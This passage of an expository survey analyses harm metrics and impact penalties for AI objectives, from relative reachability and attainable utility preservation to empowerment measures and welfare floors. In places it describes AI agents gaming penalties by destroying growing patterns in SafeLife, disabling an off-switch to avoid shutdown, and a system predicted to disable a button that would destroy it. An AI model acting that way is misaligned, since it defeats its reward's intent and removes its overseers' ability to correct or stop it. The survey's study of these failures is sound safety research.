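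Dawid and Senn's deeper objection is that there may be no fact about what would have happened to a patient unless the world is deterministic. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, show that the standard limits still hold if outcomes depend partly on chance. They also narrow the limits by assuming that no hidden trait makes an outcome nearly certain. If everyone has at least a 10% chance of each outcome under either option, the range in the earlier example shrinks from 0–40% to 8–32%.

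When outcomes depend on chance, however, a metric that counts individual harms can penalise bad luck. Suppose a doctor swaps one sugar pill for an identical one, and each patient has a 50% chance of recovering with either pill. If the two outcomes are independent, 25% of patients would have recovered with the first pill but not with the second, so they count as harmed by the swap. The average effect, which is zero, is a better guide to whether the doctor did anything wrong.

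Counting how many people are harmed, but not how badly, can also produce a cycle. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example in which patients with latent tuberculosis can have no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics. Its table ranks the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
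| No treatment | Rank 1 for a sixth of patients, rank 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | Rank 2 for half, rank 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | Rank 3 for five-sixths, rank 6 for the rest |

At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, but at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switched to the option that helped at least as many people as it harmed could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment. The average rank is 3.5 for all three options, so a rule based on averages rates them equally. Richens and colleagues' penalty avoids the cycle if the baseline stays fixed, because it accounts for the size of each loss and gives every option a single score. Calculating that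 score still requires a causal model, and two models that fit the same trials perfectly can give different scores.

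## What AI impact penalties average over

To penalise an AI system for harm to each person, a designer needs a causal model of what would otherwise have happened to that person. The best-known impact penalties don't need this model because they measure what the agent could still do after acting, without counting people. They combine these measurements over possible states of the agent's environment or over goals it might pursue.

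### Why researchers penalised side effects

A designer who asks a robot to carry a box across a room usually wants it to leave the vases intact, but may not think to include that in the objective. If the objective rewards only speed, the robot does better by breaking a vase whenever that saves time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that harmful side effects may multiply in complex environments, and discussed general ways to "prevent or at least bound the incidental harm". Nobody can list every object an agent should leave alone, so researchers looked for a single penalty that would cover them all.

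As Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, most of these proposals subtract a penalty term, weighted by λ, in which deviation from a baseline state takes the place of harm to people. The baseline is often the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes in a recent summary. For the best-known penalties, the deviation is a weighted sum:

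deviation = sum over x of w(x) × f(V(x) in the baseline state − V(x) in the current state)

Here x is a "source of value", V(x) is how good a state is according to x, w(x) is a weight, and f determines whether gains count as well as losses. Each x could be a person's welfare, but in the two penalties below it is a state or a goal.

### Averaging over states

Earlier methods penalised an agent for making its starting state unreachable. Breaking one vase already does that, so breaking a hundred costs no more. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted a penalty that grows with the damage. Their measure, relative reachability, is

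d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × sum over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state and |S| is the number of states. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it cannot. The "max" does the same job as in the formula for harm, so states that become newly reachable do not make up for states that the agent can no longer reach.

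In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a room contains two vases, which gives four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. After breaking the first vase, the agent can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5.

With any number of vases, each breakage halves the number of reachable states, so the penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 1/2^k. The first breakage adds 0.5 however many vases there are, and the tenth adds only about 0.001. If each vase stood for one household's well, an agent that had ruined ten wells could ruin a thousand more and add almost nothing to its penalty.

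Calculating relative reachability exactly means comparing every pair of states, which is impractical outside very small environments. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead, and a list like that can dilute a harm to one group. Suppose a designer lists 1,000 equally weighted states, and only 10 of them require a certain village to have water in its reservoir. If the agent permanently drains the reservoir and every other state stays reachable, then

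penalty = (10 × 1 + 990 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.01

If the designer adds 9,000 states unrelated to the village, the penalty falls to 0.001, even though the villagers have lost just as much.

A larger λ can offset the division but not the equal weights. An action that makes 20 unimportant states unreachable, such as particular arrangements of office furniture, gets a penalty of 0.02 on the original list. That is twice the penalty for draining the reservoir, whatever λ is.

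Dilution therefore depends on how the designer describes the world. If the states covered every combination of independent facts, as they do for the vases, draining the reservoir would remove half of them and the penalty would be 0.5. If the designer lists representative states instead, the penalty depends on how many of them happen to involve the village.

### Averaging over goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with a set of auxiliary goals. Their agent receives the following reward for taking action a in state s:

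R(s, a) − λ × [sum over goals i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|] / Scale(s)

R is the reward for the task, and ∅ means doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect under goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as it could. Scale(s) is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), which makes the penalty a fraction of the agent's total ability to achieve the goals. Later versions divide by the number of goals instead, so the penalty is a plain average.

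A designer can choose the auxiliary goals or generate them at random, by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. Random goals worked surprisingly well in small grid environments. In one, the agent's shortest route pushes a crate into a corner, where the agent can never retrieve it. Five random goals were enough to make the agent take a longer route, presumably because a stuck crate gets in the way of many goals.

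A penalty based on random goals is much less sensitive than relative reachability to the loss of a few states out of many. Suppose that the agent can move freely among the 1,000 states and stay in whichever one a goal rewards most. Losing 10 states affects a random goal only if its best state is among them, which has a 1% chance. Even then, the agent can switch to the best remaining state, which is worse by only about 0.001 on average. The expected loss per goal is about 0.00001, a thousandth of the penalty under relative reachability. With 30 random goals, the default number in the 2019 experiments, there is a 74% chance that the loss affects none of them.

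Few environments allow such free movement, so the real dilution may be much smaller. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, tested how well the method keeps an agent's options open. Their agents acted for ten steps, learned their true goal and then pursued it. The penalised agent did better than an unpenalised one on 78% of 1,000 random true goals in the crate environment, but on only 49% in an environment where the side effect was bumping into a person.

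The penalised agent avoided the person, and it scored far better than the unpenalised one on a goal that explicitly forbade the collision. But for about half the random goals, avoiding the person left the agent no better off. Turner and colleagues are unsure why the two environments differ. The result is consistent with a remark in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) that the futures these methods protect are "the agent's own options", since an agent may be able to pursue most goals equally well whether or not it has hurt somebody.

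### What the weights require someone to know

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others, and suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. If each of the 10 states involving the reservoir has a weight of 50 and the other 990 have a weight of 1, the penalty for draining it rises from 0.01 to 500/1,490, or about 0.34.

Whoever chooses that weight has to know that the village depends on the reservoir and decide how much this matters compared with everything else on the list. Human feedback helps only if the people giving it know about the village or ask the villagers. The penalties were supposed to save designers from listing every side effect in advance, but setting good weights requires much of the same work.

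The 2022 paper by Turner and colleagues gives the weights a more precise meaning. The agent starts with a provisional objective and learns the true one later, so it should balance reward now against its ability to pursue the true objective later. Each possible objective counts in proportion to its probability. A designer who thinks there is a 1% chance that the true objective involves the reservoir would give such objectives 1% of the weight. But Turner and colleagues concede that these probabilities are also hard to specify. Lindner and colleagues similarly conclude that existing measures still depend on some notion of which side effects are good or bad.

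The level of detail in the agent's description of the world matters too. In a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually changes almost everything, including the weather, so a penalty on every small difference would stop the agent from acting. Lindner and colleagues discuss Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's proposal to use coarser features. For example, an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop should work with broad aggregates rather than model each customer. This is sensible for forecasting, but if the impact penalty uses only total sales, an agent could overcharge twenty customers, undercharge others by the same total and incur no penalty.

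### SafeLife and its two scores

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test of side effects. The test is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid and must either build patterns in marked squares or remove red cells, then leave through an exit.

Other patterns have no effect on the agent's reward. Green patterns are fragile and do not usually recover from damage. Yellow patterns tend to grow back because they come from "spawners", which create new cells at random. Wainwright and Eckersley measured the damage to each colour separately by comparing the board after the agent had acted with how it would have developed without the agent. Their official safety score used only the green cells.

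They also trained agents with a penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table averages results for removing red cells on boards with spawners, over 100 levels played ten times each. Performance and damage are fractions of the maximum possible. A yellow score of about 0.1 means no damage, because random growth alone produces that much difference.

| Penalty λ | Task performance | Green damage | Yellow damage | Average steps |
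|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 131 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 988 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 998 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1,001 |

A penalty of λ = 0.5 made the agent about 18% safer if only green damage is counted, but yellow damage rose from nothing measurable to 91% of the maximum. Every new yellow cell counted as a departure from the starting state, so the agent could reduce its penalty by destroying the yellow patterns as they grew. At λ = 1.5, the agent left both colours alone but did hardly any of its task.

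The damage came mainly from a bad baseline, since a comparison with doing nothing would not have penalized the agent for natural growth. Reporting the colours separately revealed the damage, although averaging had not caused it. The effect also varied with the task. When the agent had to build patterns instead, penalties of 0.5 and 1.0 left yellow damage almost unchanged.

Later penalties gave better results. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. A neural network compressed each view of the board into one number, and the auxiliary goal rewarded the agent for making that number large. In a building task with spawners, the penalised agent earned 111% of the reward that an unpenalised agent did and caused 39% of the side effects. But when the task was to clear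 red cells, the method removed only about a quarter of the side effects. Averaging over four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one also gave surprisingly poor results.

In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) trained a "safe" agent only to avoid side effects, and penalised the main agent for choosing actions differently from the safe one. This worked about as well as penalising side effects directly, and a safe agent trained on one task could guide agents on other tasks.

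Neither study repeated the comparison between colours. Turner and colleagues scored only damage to green cells, even in the task with yellow spawners, and Miret and colleagues reported one overall side-effect score per task. Their results therefore do not show whether the new methods also protected green patterns at the expense of yellow ones.

### Allowances for each step and each copy

Attainable utility preservation compares each action with doing nothing at that step. If the baseline were instead a world in which the agent never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt would have an incentive to put it back on the belt afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Comparing one step at a time removes that incentive.

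Comparing an action with doing nothing for one step can also make a large effect look small. In an example from the 2019 paper by Turner and colleagues, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Disabling the switch immediately lets the agent stay active for a long time. But if it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty reflects only one step's difference. With the settings in their experiments, the penalty is 1 instead of 250. They recommend looking several steps ahead, which requires a model of the environment.

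An allowance for small effects can also let large damage build up unpenalized. Suppose the village's reservoir holds 50,000 cubic metres, and an agent that manages irrigation may take up to 10 cubic metres per step without penalty. It can empty the reservoir in 5,000 steps without ever being penalized. A running total fixes this for one agent, just as it does for one person's repeated small harms.

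But a running total for each agent does not limit what many agents do together. Suppose 10,000 copies of the irrigation agent work on different farms, and each may take 10 cubic metres in total. If each tries to take 8, they all stay within their allowance, but the combined demand is 80,000 cubic metres and the reservoir runs dry.

Removing the allowance does not necessarily help. If one copy had done nothing, the other 9,999 would still have tried to take 79,992 cubic metres, and the village would have lost its water anyway. So if each copy is compared with a baseline in which only that copy is switched off, every copy's penalty for the village's loss is zero. This is the same problem as in the two gunmen example, but with 10,000 agents. Armstrong and Levinstein define their baseline as a world in which the AI system was never turned on. The penalty is zero if "the system" means one copy,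 but the comparison captures the whole loss if it means all 10,000.

A company that runs all the copies could give them a shared budget and baseline. When different companies run the agents, somebody has to divide the responsibility. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes penalising individual agents in a network according to a responsibility score, and derives how large the penalties must be, in its model, to keep harm below a chosen level. That approach depends on good responsibility scores, and Parfit's examples show how hard it is to divide responsibility for a joint harm. The first version of SafeLife had no multi-agent tasks, so its results give no evidence about how impact penalties work across copies.

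### Whether these penalties were meant to measure social harm

Defenders of impact penalties can reply to this criticism that the penalties are meant mainly to stop an AI system from acquiring so much power that people can no longer correct it, not to audit harm to villages or customers. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), places attainable utility preservation in that context. The formula fits this purpose because it penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalised only losses, an agent that expected its operators to shut it down could avoid shutdown without any penalty.

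Averaging can dilute a loss to one group, but it is much less of a problem for detecting when an agent gains power. Money, computing capacity and freedom from human control help with almost any goal, so acquiring them changes most of the terms in the average. If an action raises an agent's ability by 0.5 on 900 of 1,000 equally weighted goals, the average change is 0.45. That is 45 times the penalty for draining the reservoir in the earlier example, and getting this result doesn't require deciding which goals matter.

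This is a good defence of the formula, but it covers only part of the original goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* covered incidental harm in general, and the 2019 paper by Turner and colleagues mentions injured factory workers as well as resistance to correction. Even if a low penalty is evidence that an agent has gained little power, it is poor evidence that the agent has harmed nobody.

Copies remain a problem even when the designer is concerned only about power. If 10,000 copies each acquire a little money or computing capacity, together they may control a great deal even if no single copy's abilities change much. To guard against that, the designer has to measure the copies' combined abilities against a baseline in which none of them is running.

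## Penalties and limits defined over people

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation measure what an agent can still do, so they count harm to people only when it limits the agent. Other researchers have put people's welfare or power directly into an AI system's objective. The designer must then decide how to combine one person's loss with another's. Researchers have proposed at least four ways to do this, and each misses a different pattern of harm.

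### Rewarding an agent for other people's prospects

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, study an agent that finishes its own task and then leaves the world to others. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the agent maximises

reward for its own task + c × F

where c is a "caring coefficient" and F measures how good a state the agent has left for everyone else. To calculate F, the designer needs a list of value functions. Each one, V, gives the total reward that somebody can expect from a given state onwards, and p is its probability or weight.

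The result depends heavily on the rule used for F. The table compares three versions, using the payment system again, with each of the 900,000 outsiders saving 1 pound. In this example, welfare is money, everyone has equal weight, and everyone starts with 20,000 pounds except one outsider, who starts with 5,000. Each entry is the change in F, in pounds, compared with leaving everything as it was.

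| Version of F | Formula | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | Sum of p × V(end) | +0.70 | +0.70 |
| Worst-off person | Lowest V(end) | +1 | +1 |
| Losses only | Sum of p × min(V(end), V(start)) | −0.20 | −0.20 |

An agent that maximises average welfare offsets the group's losses against the outsiders' savings, so it counts both cases as improvements, even though 20 people in case B lose 10,000 pounds each.

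The worst-off version also rewards both cases, because the poorest person is the outsider who gained a pound, and the 20 victims still have 10,000 pounds each. The change would still be +1 if all 100,000 members of the group lost 14,000 pounds, because they would still have more than the outsider. Without that outsider, the changes in the two cases would be −2 and −10,000, so whether the agent takes the group's losses into account depends on one unrelated poor person.

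Only the losses-only version records damage here. It ignores gains above the starting level, so its score is a constant minus the weighted sum of harms, measured from the starting state. It therefore gives the two cases the same score, as a plain sum does.

The list of value functions matters as much as the formula. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues allow each entry to represent a different person, a guess about the same person, or several people combined. If an entry is a household total, one member's gain can cancel another's loss before the agent applies any of these rules, so even the rule that counts only losses can miss the harm.

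They also allow a separate caring coefficient for each person. In one example, an agent's shortest route crosses a garden, and the owner loses 20 points if the agent takes it. With a coefficient of 0 for the owner, the agent walks through. At 1 it takes a longer route, and at 10 it gives up 50 points to build a fence that also keeps a third agent out. But in the worst-off version, the coefficient multiplies each person's welfare before the agent looks for the minimum. If welfare is positive, doubling someone's coefficient makes them look twice as well off, so the agent protects them less.

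### What the grid experiments tested

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world loosely based on the game Minecraft. Two agents each have to make a box, which takes wood, a hammer and a key to the factory, but there is only one key. The table shows the results when both agents acted at the same time and the first received c times the second's reward in addition to its own.

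| Caring coefficient c | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The rewards determine the thresholds for c. Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 point and raises the second agent's by 90, so it is worthwhile once c exceeds 1/90. Waiting lowers the first agent's reward by another 8 points and raises the second agent's by 8, so it is worthwhile only when c exceeds 1.

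In a version where the agents took turns, a first agent with a high coefficient c also carried extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the second agent. The combined reward was highest at a middle value of c, because beyond that point the first agent gave up more than the second gained.

So a very small amount of concern prevented most of the damage. But with only one other agent, the average welfare of others is the same as the welfare of the worst-off, so these experiments don't test how to combine the welfare of several people.

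In a separate example, the rules do lead to different choices. Several agents enter a room from different points to play with a doll, and the first agent has to decide where to leave it. If it uses average welfare, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. If it considers only the worst case, it shortens the walk of whoever is furthest away. If it counts only losses, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one agent's walk longer.

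Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for obtaining realistic value functions, and that different people's rewards may be on different scales. An agent could also put off a penalty for the state it leaves behind by never finishing. They prove that this cannot be optimal if the agent is able to finish, receives a negative reward at every step, and doesn't discount the future.

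### A fixed penalty for unequal harm

None of these formulas checks whether the losses fall on one community. The metric of Beckers and colleagues does, through its fixed penalty, α:

H = sum of harms + α, if a listed group's average harm exceeds the population's average by more than β

H = sum of harms, otherwise

Suppose β is 0.05 and 1,000 units of harm fall on a community of 5,000 in a population of 100,000. The community's average harm is 0.20 and the population's is 0.01. The gap of 0.19 exceeds β, so the metric adds the penalty. If the same 1,000 units fall on a group of 25,000, the group's average is 0.04. The gap is 0.03, so the metric adds no penalty, although this group also bears all the harm.

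The dividing line is easy to find. If a group makes up a fraction g of the population and bears all the harm, then

gap = population average × (1/g − 1)

With an average of 0.01, the gap exceeds 0.05 only if g is below one-sixth, meaning the group has fewer than about 16,700 people. The metric is good at detecting harm concentrated on a small listed group, but a larger group can suffer the same total harm without triggering the penalty.

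A fixed penalty also does not account for inequality within the margin or any increase beyond it. Up to 263 units could fall entirely on the community of 5,000 without the gap exceeding 0.05. Above that gap, a policy that puts all 1,000 units on a group of 14,000 gets the same score as one that puts them on a group of 1,000, although the average harm in the smaller group is 14 times as high. Beckers and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that if every available policy disproportionately harms a listed group, the choice again depends on the plain sum.

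They suggest that a designer can make α large enough that a policy which singles out no group always wins. But a large α can encourage levelling down. The system could narrow the community's gap from 0.19 to 0.05 by harming each of the other 95,000 people by about 0.147 units. This would add 14,000 units of harm but still lower the score whenever α is greater than 14,000.

Listing very small groups, which Beckers and colleagues also suggest, would protect individuals, but it can remove the difference in penalty between harming a targeted community and harming scattered victims. Suppose the designer knows in advance which 1,000 people will each lose 1 unit. If every individual counts as a listed group, each victim's loss exceeds the population average by 0.99, and the penalty applies wherever the victims live. The two policies then score the same, as they do under an anonymous metric.

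### Measuring what people can still choose

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that an AI system should protect people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of goals. This doesn't require identifying the goals people actually have. Attainable utility preservation also considers many possible goals, but it measures the agent's ability to reach them, while this approach measures people's ability.

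For each person, the system estimates the chance, C, of reaching each possible goal, with a discount for delay. It then calculates

I = log2(sum of C^ζ over all goals)

where ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. Someone who can choose with certainty among k goals has log2 k bits of power, which is 1 bit for two goals and 10 bits for 1,024. With ζ = 2, a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals amounts to no power at all, because 4 × 0.5² = 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

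The aggregate for the whole population is

P = −log2(sum of 2^(−ξ × I) over all people)

where ξ (xi) sets the aversion to inequality. At ξ = 1, someone who can choose among k goals adds 1/k to the sum. People with few options therefore dominate it, and taking an option from one of them does far more damage to P than taking one from somebody with many.

Suppose that 1,000 people each start with the same power, I, of at least 10 bits, and that ξ = 1. The sum is 1,000 × 2^(−I). If 100 of them lose 0.1 bits each, their terms grow by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 1.0718, so

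new sum = (900 + 100 × 1.0718) × 2^(−I) = 1,007.18 × 2^(−I)

fall in P = log2(1,007.18 / 1,000) ≈ 0.010 bits

If one person loses 10 bits instead, that person's term grows by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024:

new sum = (999 + 1,024) × 2^(−I) = 2,023 × 2^(−I)

fall in P = log2(2,023 / 1,000) ≈ 1.02 bits

The people lose 10 bits in total either way, but the concentrated loss counts almost 100 times as much. The thin loss still counts, however. Even if all 1,000 people lost 0.01 bits each, P would fall by 0.01. In this respect the aggregate resembles a penalty that adds the square of each loss to the loss itself, and it avoids the main defect of a cut-off.

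For small losses, the effect on P also behaves like an average, so it shrinks as the population grows. Among a million equally powerful people, one person's loss of 10 bits would lower P by only about 0.0015 bits.

Such small differences matter because Heitzig and Potham want the system to maximise "softly", choosing better actions more often without always taking the best one, in case the metric is wrong. In the simplest setting, with a single decision and no uncertainty, the probability of an action is proportional to 2^(b × P), where a larger b favours higher values of P more strongly. With b = 5 and a population of 1,000, if its only alternative were to do nothing, the system would cause the concentrated loss above about 3% of the time and the thin one about 49% of the time, even though neither would benefit anyone. A larger b would make both losses less likely, but would also make the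 system rely more heavily on an imperfect metric.

### How far a person's last choice is safe

In the earlier paper *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) chose ξ = 1 partly to protect a person's last binary choice. If one person falls from 1 bit of power to none, no gain to a single other person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for the loss.

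This protection can fail if enough other people gain. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, so the sum is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. If the first loses their last choice, that person's term rises from 1/2 to 1. If the other two rise to 3 bits each, their terms fall to 1/8 each, and the new sum is 1.25. The lower sum means that aggregate power has gone up. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains by k others who start with 1 bit each cannot compensate for the loss when k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting against gains by 1,000 others takes a ξ of about 10.

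A much higher ξ makes the aggregate depend almost entirely on the least powerful people. A large group can then lose many options with little effect on P if somebody else has even fewer. A reward for the worst-off person's welfare has the same problem.

The aggregate is also designed to ignore who each person is, so it cannot detect harm aimed at one community. Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative that would measure a group's collective power to reach shared goals, but they don't develop it.

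Individual power counts every goal equally, so it can also dilute an important loss, as relative reachability did with the reservoir. If someone can choose among 1,024 goals and loses one, their power falls by about 0.0014 bits, whether the lost goal was clean drinking water or a particular holiday.

The evidence so far is limited. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot in a small grid where a locked door blocked a human's way. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside, although nobody had told it where the human wanted to go. This is a good demonstration that an AI system can help a person without knowing their goal, but the experiment included only one human, so it didn't test aggregation across people.

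The theory also predicts some behaviour that people may not want. Since P counts only human power, a system could gain more power than the people it helps. It would probably disable a button that let people destroy it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive them of its help.

### Limits in place of penalties

A system that subtracts a penalty can always cause more harm if the benefit is large enough. A welfare floor prevents this for the worst outcomes by forbidding any choice that takes someone's welfare below a set level.

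Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to include such floors when many people share one AI model. The model repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two answers to a question. A person's welfare is the amount by which the model's choices are better for them, on average, than choosing at random:

U = average over questions of (utility of option 1 − utility of option 2) × (probability that the model picks option 1 − 1/2)

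The designer then maximises the weighted sum of everyone's welfare, with weight w for each person, provided that nobody's U falls below their floor, b.

They prove that the best choice under these limits also maximises an ordinary weighted sum in which each person's weight is w + η (eta). The extra weight η is never negative and can be positive only for someone whose welfare is exactly at the floor.

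A small example shows where the extra weight comes from. Suppose ten people, each with a weight of 1, share a model that answers one kind of question. Nine prefer the first answer by 2 units, and the tenth prefers the second by 6. The table shows the best policy for several floors.

| Floor for each person | How often the model gives the first answer | Welfare of each of the nine | Welfare of the tenth | Total |
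|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always | +1 | −3 | +6 |
| −1 | Two-thirds of the time | +1/3 | −1 | +2 |
| 0 | Half of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a floor of −1, the tenth person's extra weight is 2, which brings their total weight to 3. Their 6 units therefore count as 18, which balances the nine other people's 2 units each. The extra weight is also the rate at which total welfare falls as the floor rises, so raising the floor by 0.1 lowers total welfare by 0.2.

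A penalty with a fixed weight cannot produce the middle row. If the designer subtracts λ times the harm, the model always gives the first answer when λ is below 2 and picks at random when λ is above 2. The designer must also guess λ before knowing how people's preferences conflict, whereas a floor sets the extra weight automatically.

Floors also differ from cut-offs, because under a floor of −5 pounds a loss of 2 pounds still counts in the total at its ordinary weight, although other people's gains can outweigh it.

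### Choosing the height of the floor

Floors of zero or lower are always possible in this framework, because a model that picks at random gives everyone a welfare of zero. A floor of zero guarantees that nobody does worse than under random choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues also suggest letting each person lose at most a set fraction, such as 5%, of the most they could gain. A later version of *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) adds the highest floor that everybody can reach at once. The designer would first make the worst-off person as well off as possible, then choose the option with the highest total welfare among those that do so.

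Random choice is a mathematically convenient baseline, but a low one. A user may be above zero and still be worse off than with last year's model, or with no model at all. A floor of zero therefore does not guarantee that the system harms no one in the everyday sense.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a more flexible limit, based on "public spirit", that lets a person's loss grow with the benefit to everyone:

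(1 − γ) × person's loss ≤ γ × average gain

where γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, nobody may lose anything. In the payment system with savings for outsiders, the average gain is 0.70 pounds. Case A, where the largest loss is 2 pounds, becomes acceptable at a γ of about 0.74. Case B requires a γ of at least 0.99993. The limit therefore separates thinly spread harm from concentrated harm very sharply, although it permits both once people are public-spirited enough.

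### Results for 2,387 annotators

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their method to Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from five countries chose between answers from language models. They described each answer by 15 features and estimated the preferences of the 2,387 annotators who had made at least 20 choices. They then calculated how well each annotator would do under several ways of aligning a model.

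When the model simply maximised total welfare, some annotators ended up below zero, meaning the model was worse for them than a coin toss. The same happened under the standard method of pooling everybody's feedback, and under a rule designed so that nobody could gain by misreporting their preferences. A good average therefore concealed these annotators' results.

Floors removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and the reduction grew as the floors rose towards zero. Most of it came from a few annotators who were held exactly at their floors. If one of them left the dataset, everyone else would benefit. The tenth person in the small example is in the same position, and Fried raised a similar complaint against giving individuals a veto. Protecting a few people whose preferences conflict with everyone else's can remove much of the benefit to the rest.

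The guarantee applies to estimated preferences, which may be wrong. The later version of *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* reports that its model correctly predicted about 75% of annotators' held-out choices. Letting preferences depend on the features in a more complex way changed each annotator's estimated welfare somewhat, with a correlation of 0.79 between the two sets of estimates. The estimates of how much one annotator's participation harms another were much less reliable, with a correlation of only 0.39 between estimates from two halves of the same data.

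The experiment gives good evidence that floors work as calculated and that they have drawbacks, but weaker evidence about exactly which annotators cause those drawbacks. The floors also protect only people in the dataset, so a user whose preferences resemble no annotator's has no floor.

### Setting floors for people and for groups

Floors of zero can be restrictive, so designers often set them slightly lower, which allows harm to be spread thinly across a group. If every member of a group of 100,000 may lose up to 5 pounds, the group may lose up to 500,000 pounds without breaching any individual floor.

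Wojtowicz and colleagues note that the same method works for groups if the designer sets a floor for the weighted sum of the members' welfare instead of for one person's welfare. They report results only for individual floors, but the payment system shows how individual and group floors would interact. Suppose that nobody may lose more than 5 pounds and that the group as a whole may not lose money. The table adds cases C and D to the original ones.

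| What happens to the group | Group's total (pounds) | Individual floor of −5 | Group floor of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all 100,000 members lose 2 pounds | −200,000 | Met | Broken |
| B: 20 members lose 10,000 pounds | −200,000 | Broken | Broken |
| C: 20 members lose 10,000 pounds and the other 99,980 gain 3 | +99,940 | Broken | Met |
| D: 50,000 members lose 4 pounds and the other 50,000 gain 4 | 0 | Met | Met |

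Case A passes the individual floor, and case C passes the group floor because small gains to most members hide the ruin of 20 people. If outsiders save 900,000 pounds in every case, C has the highest total of the four, so a system with only the group floor would choose it. A system with both floors would choose D.

The two floors also change people's weights in different ways. If the group's floor creates an extra weight η(group), a member's weight becomes

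w × (1 + η(group)) + η(individual)

The group floor raises every member's weight in the same proportion, including the weights of members who are doing well, so only the 20 victims' own individual floors can give them special protection in case C.

A group floor adds nothing if the individual floors already guarantee it. If every member has a floor of zero, for example, the group's total cannot be negative. Group floors become useful when the designer lowers the individual floors to keep the cost down. They also depend less on accurate estimates for each person, because individual errors partly cancel in the total unless they are all in the same direction.

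Case D passes both tests, although 50,000 people lose a total of 200,000 pounds. If the losers are a random half of the group, many people would accept this as an ordinary policy with small winners and losers. If they are all women, it looks much more like discrimination, and the designer needs a separate floor for women in that region. Kearns and colleagues' search for badly treated subgroups could help find such cases, and the designer could add a floor for each one. Each extra floor either lowers the highest total available or leaves it unchanged.

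Even both floors together can allow a rare disaster, because each person's welfare is an average over many questions. Suppose a model gives someone 999 answers that are each 1 unit better than a random choice, and one that is 900 units worse. Their average is still about +0.1, so a floor of zero permits the disastrous answer. To prevent it, the designer would have to limit the damage from each answer, or apply the floor to each possible outcome instead of the average.

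Somebody also has to choose the floors, the groups and the baseline. The later version of *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* acknowledges that whoever chooses them gains power, and leaves open who that should be. It adds that developers who pool feedback already make a similar choice when they decide whom to recruit as annotators, usually without stating how much each person's welfare will count.
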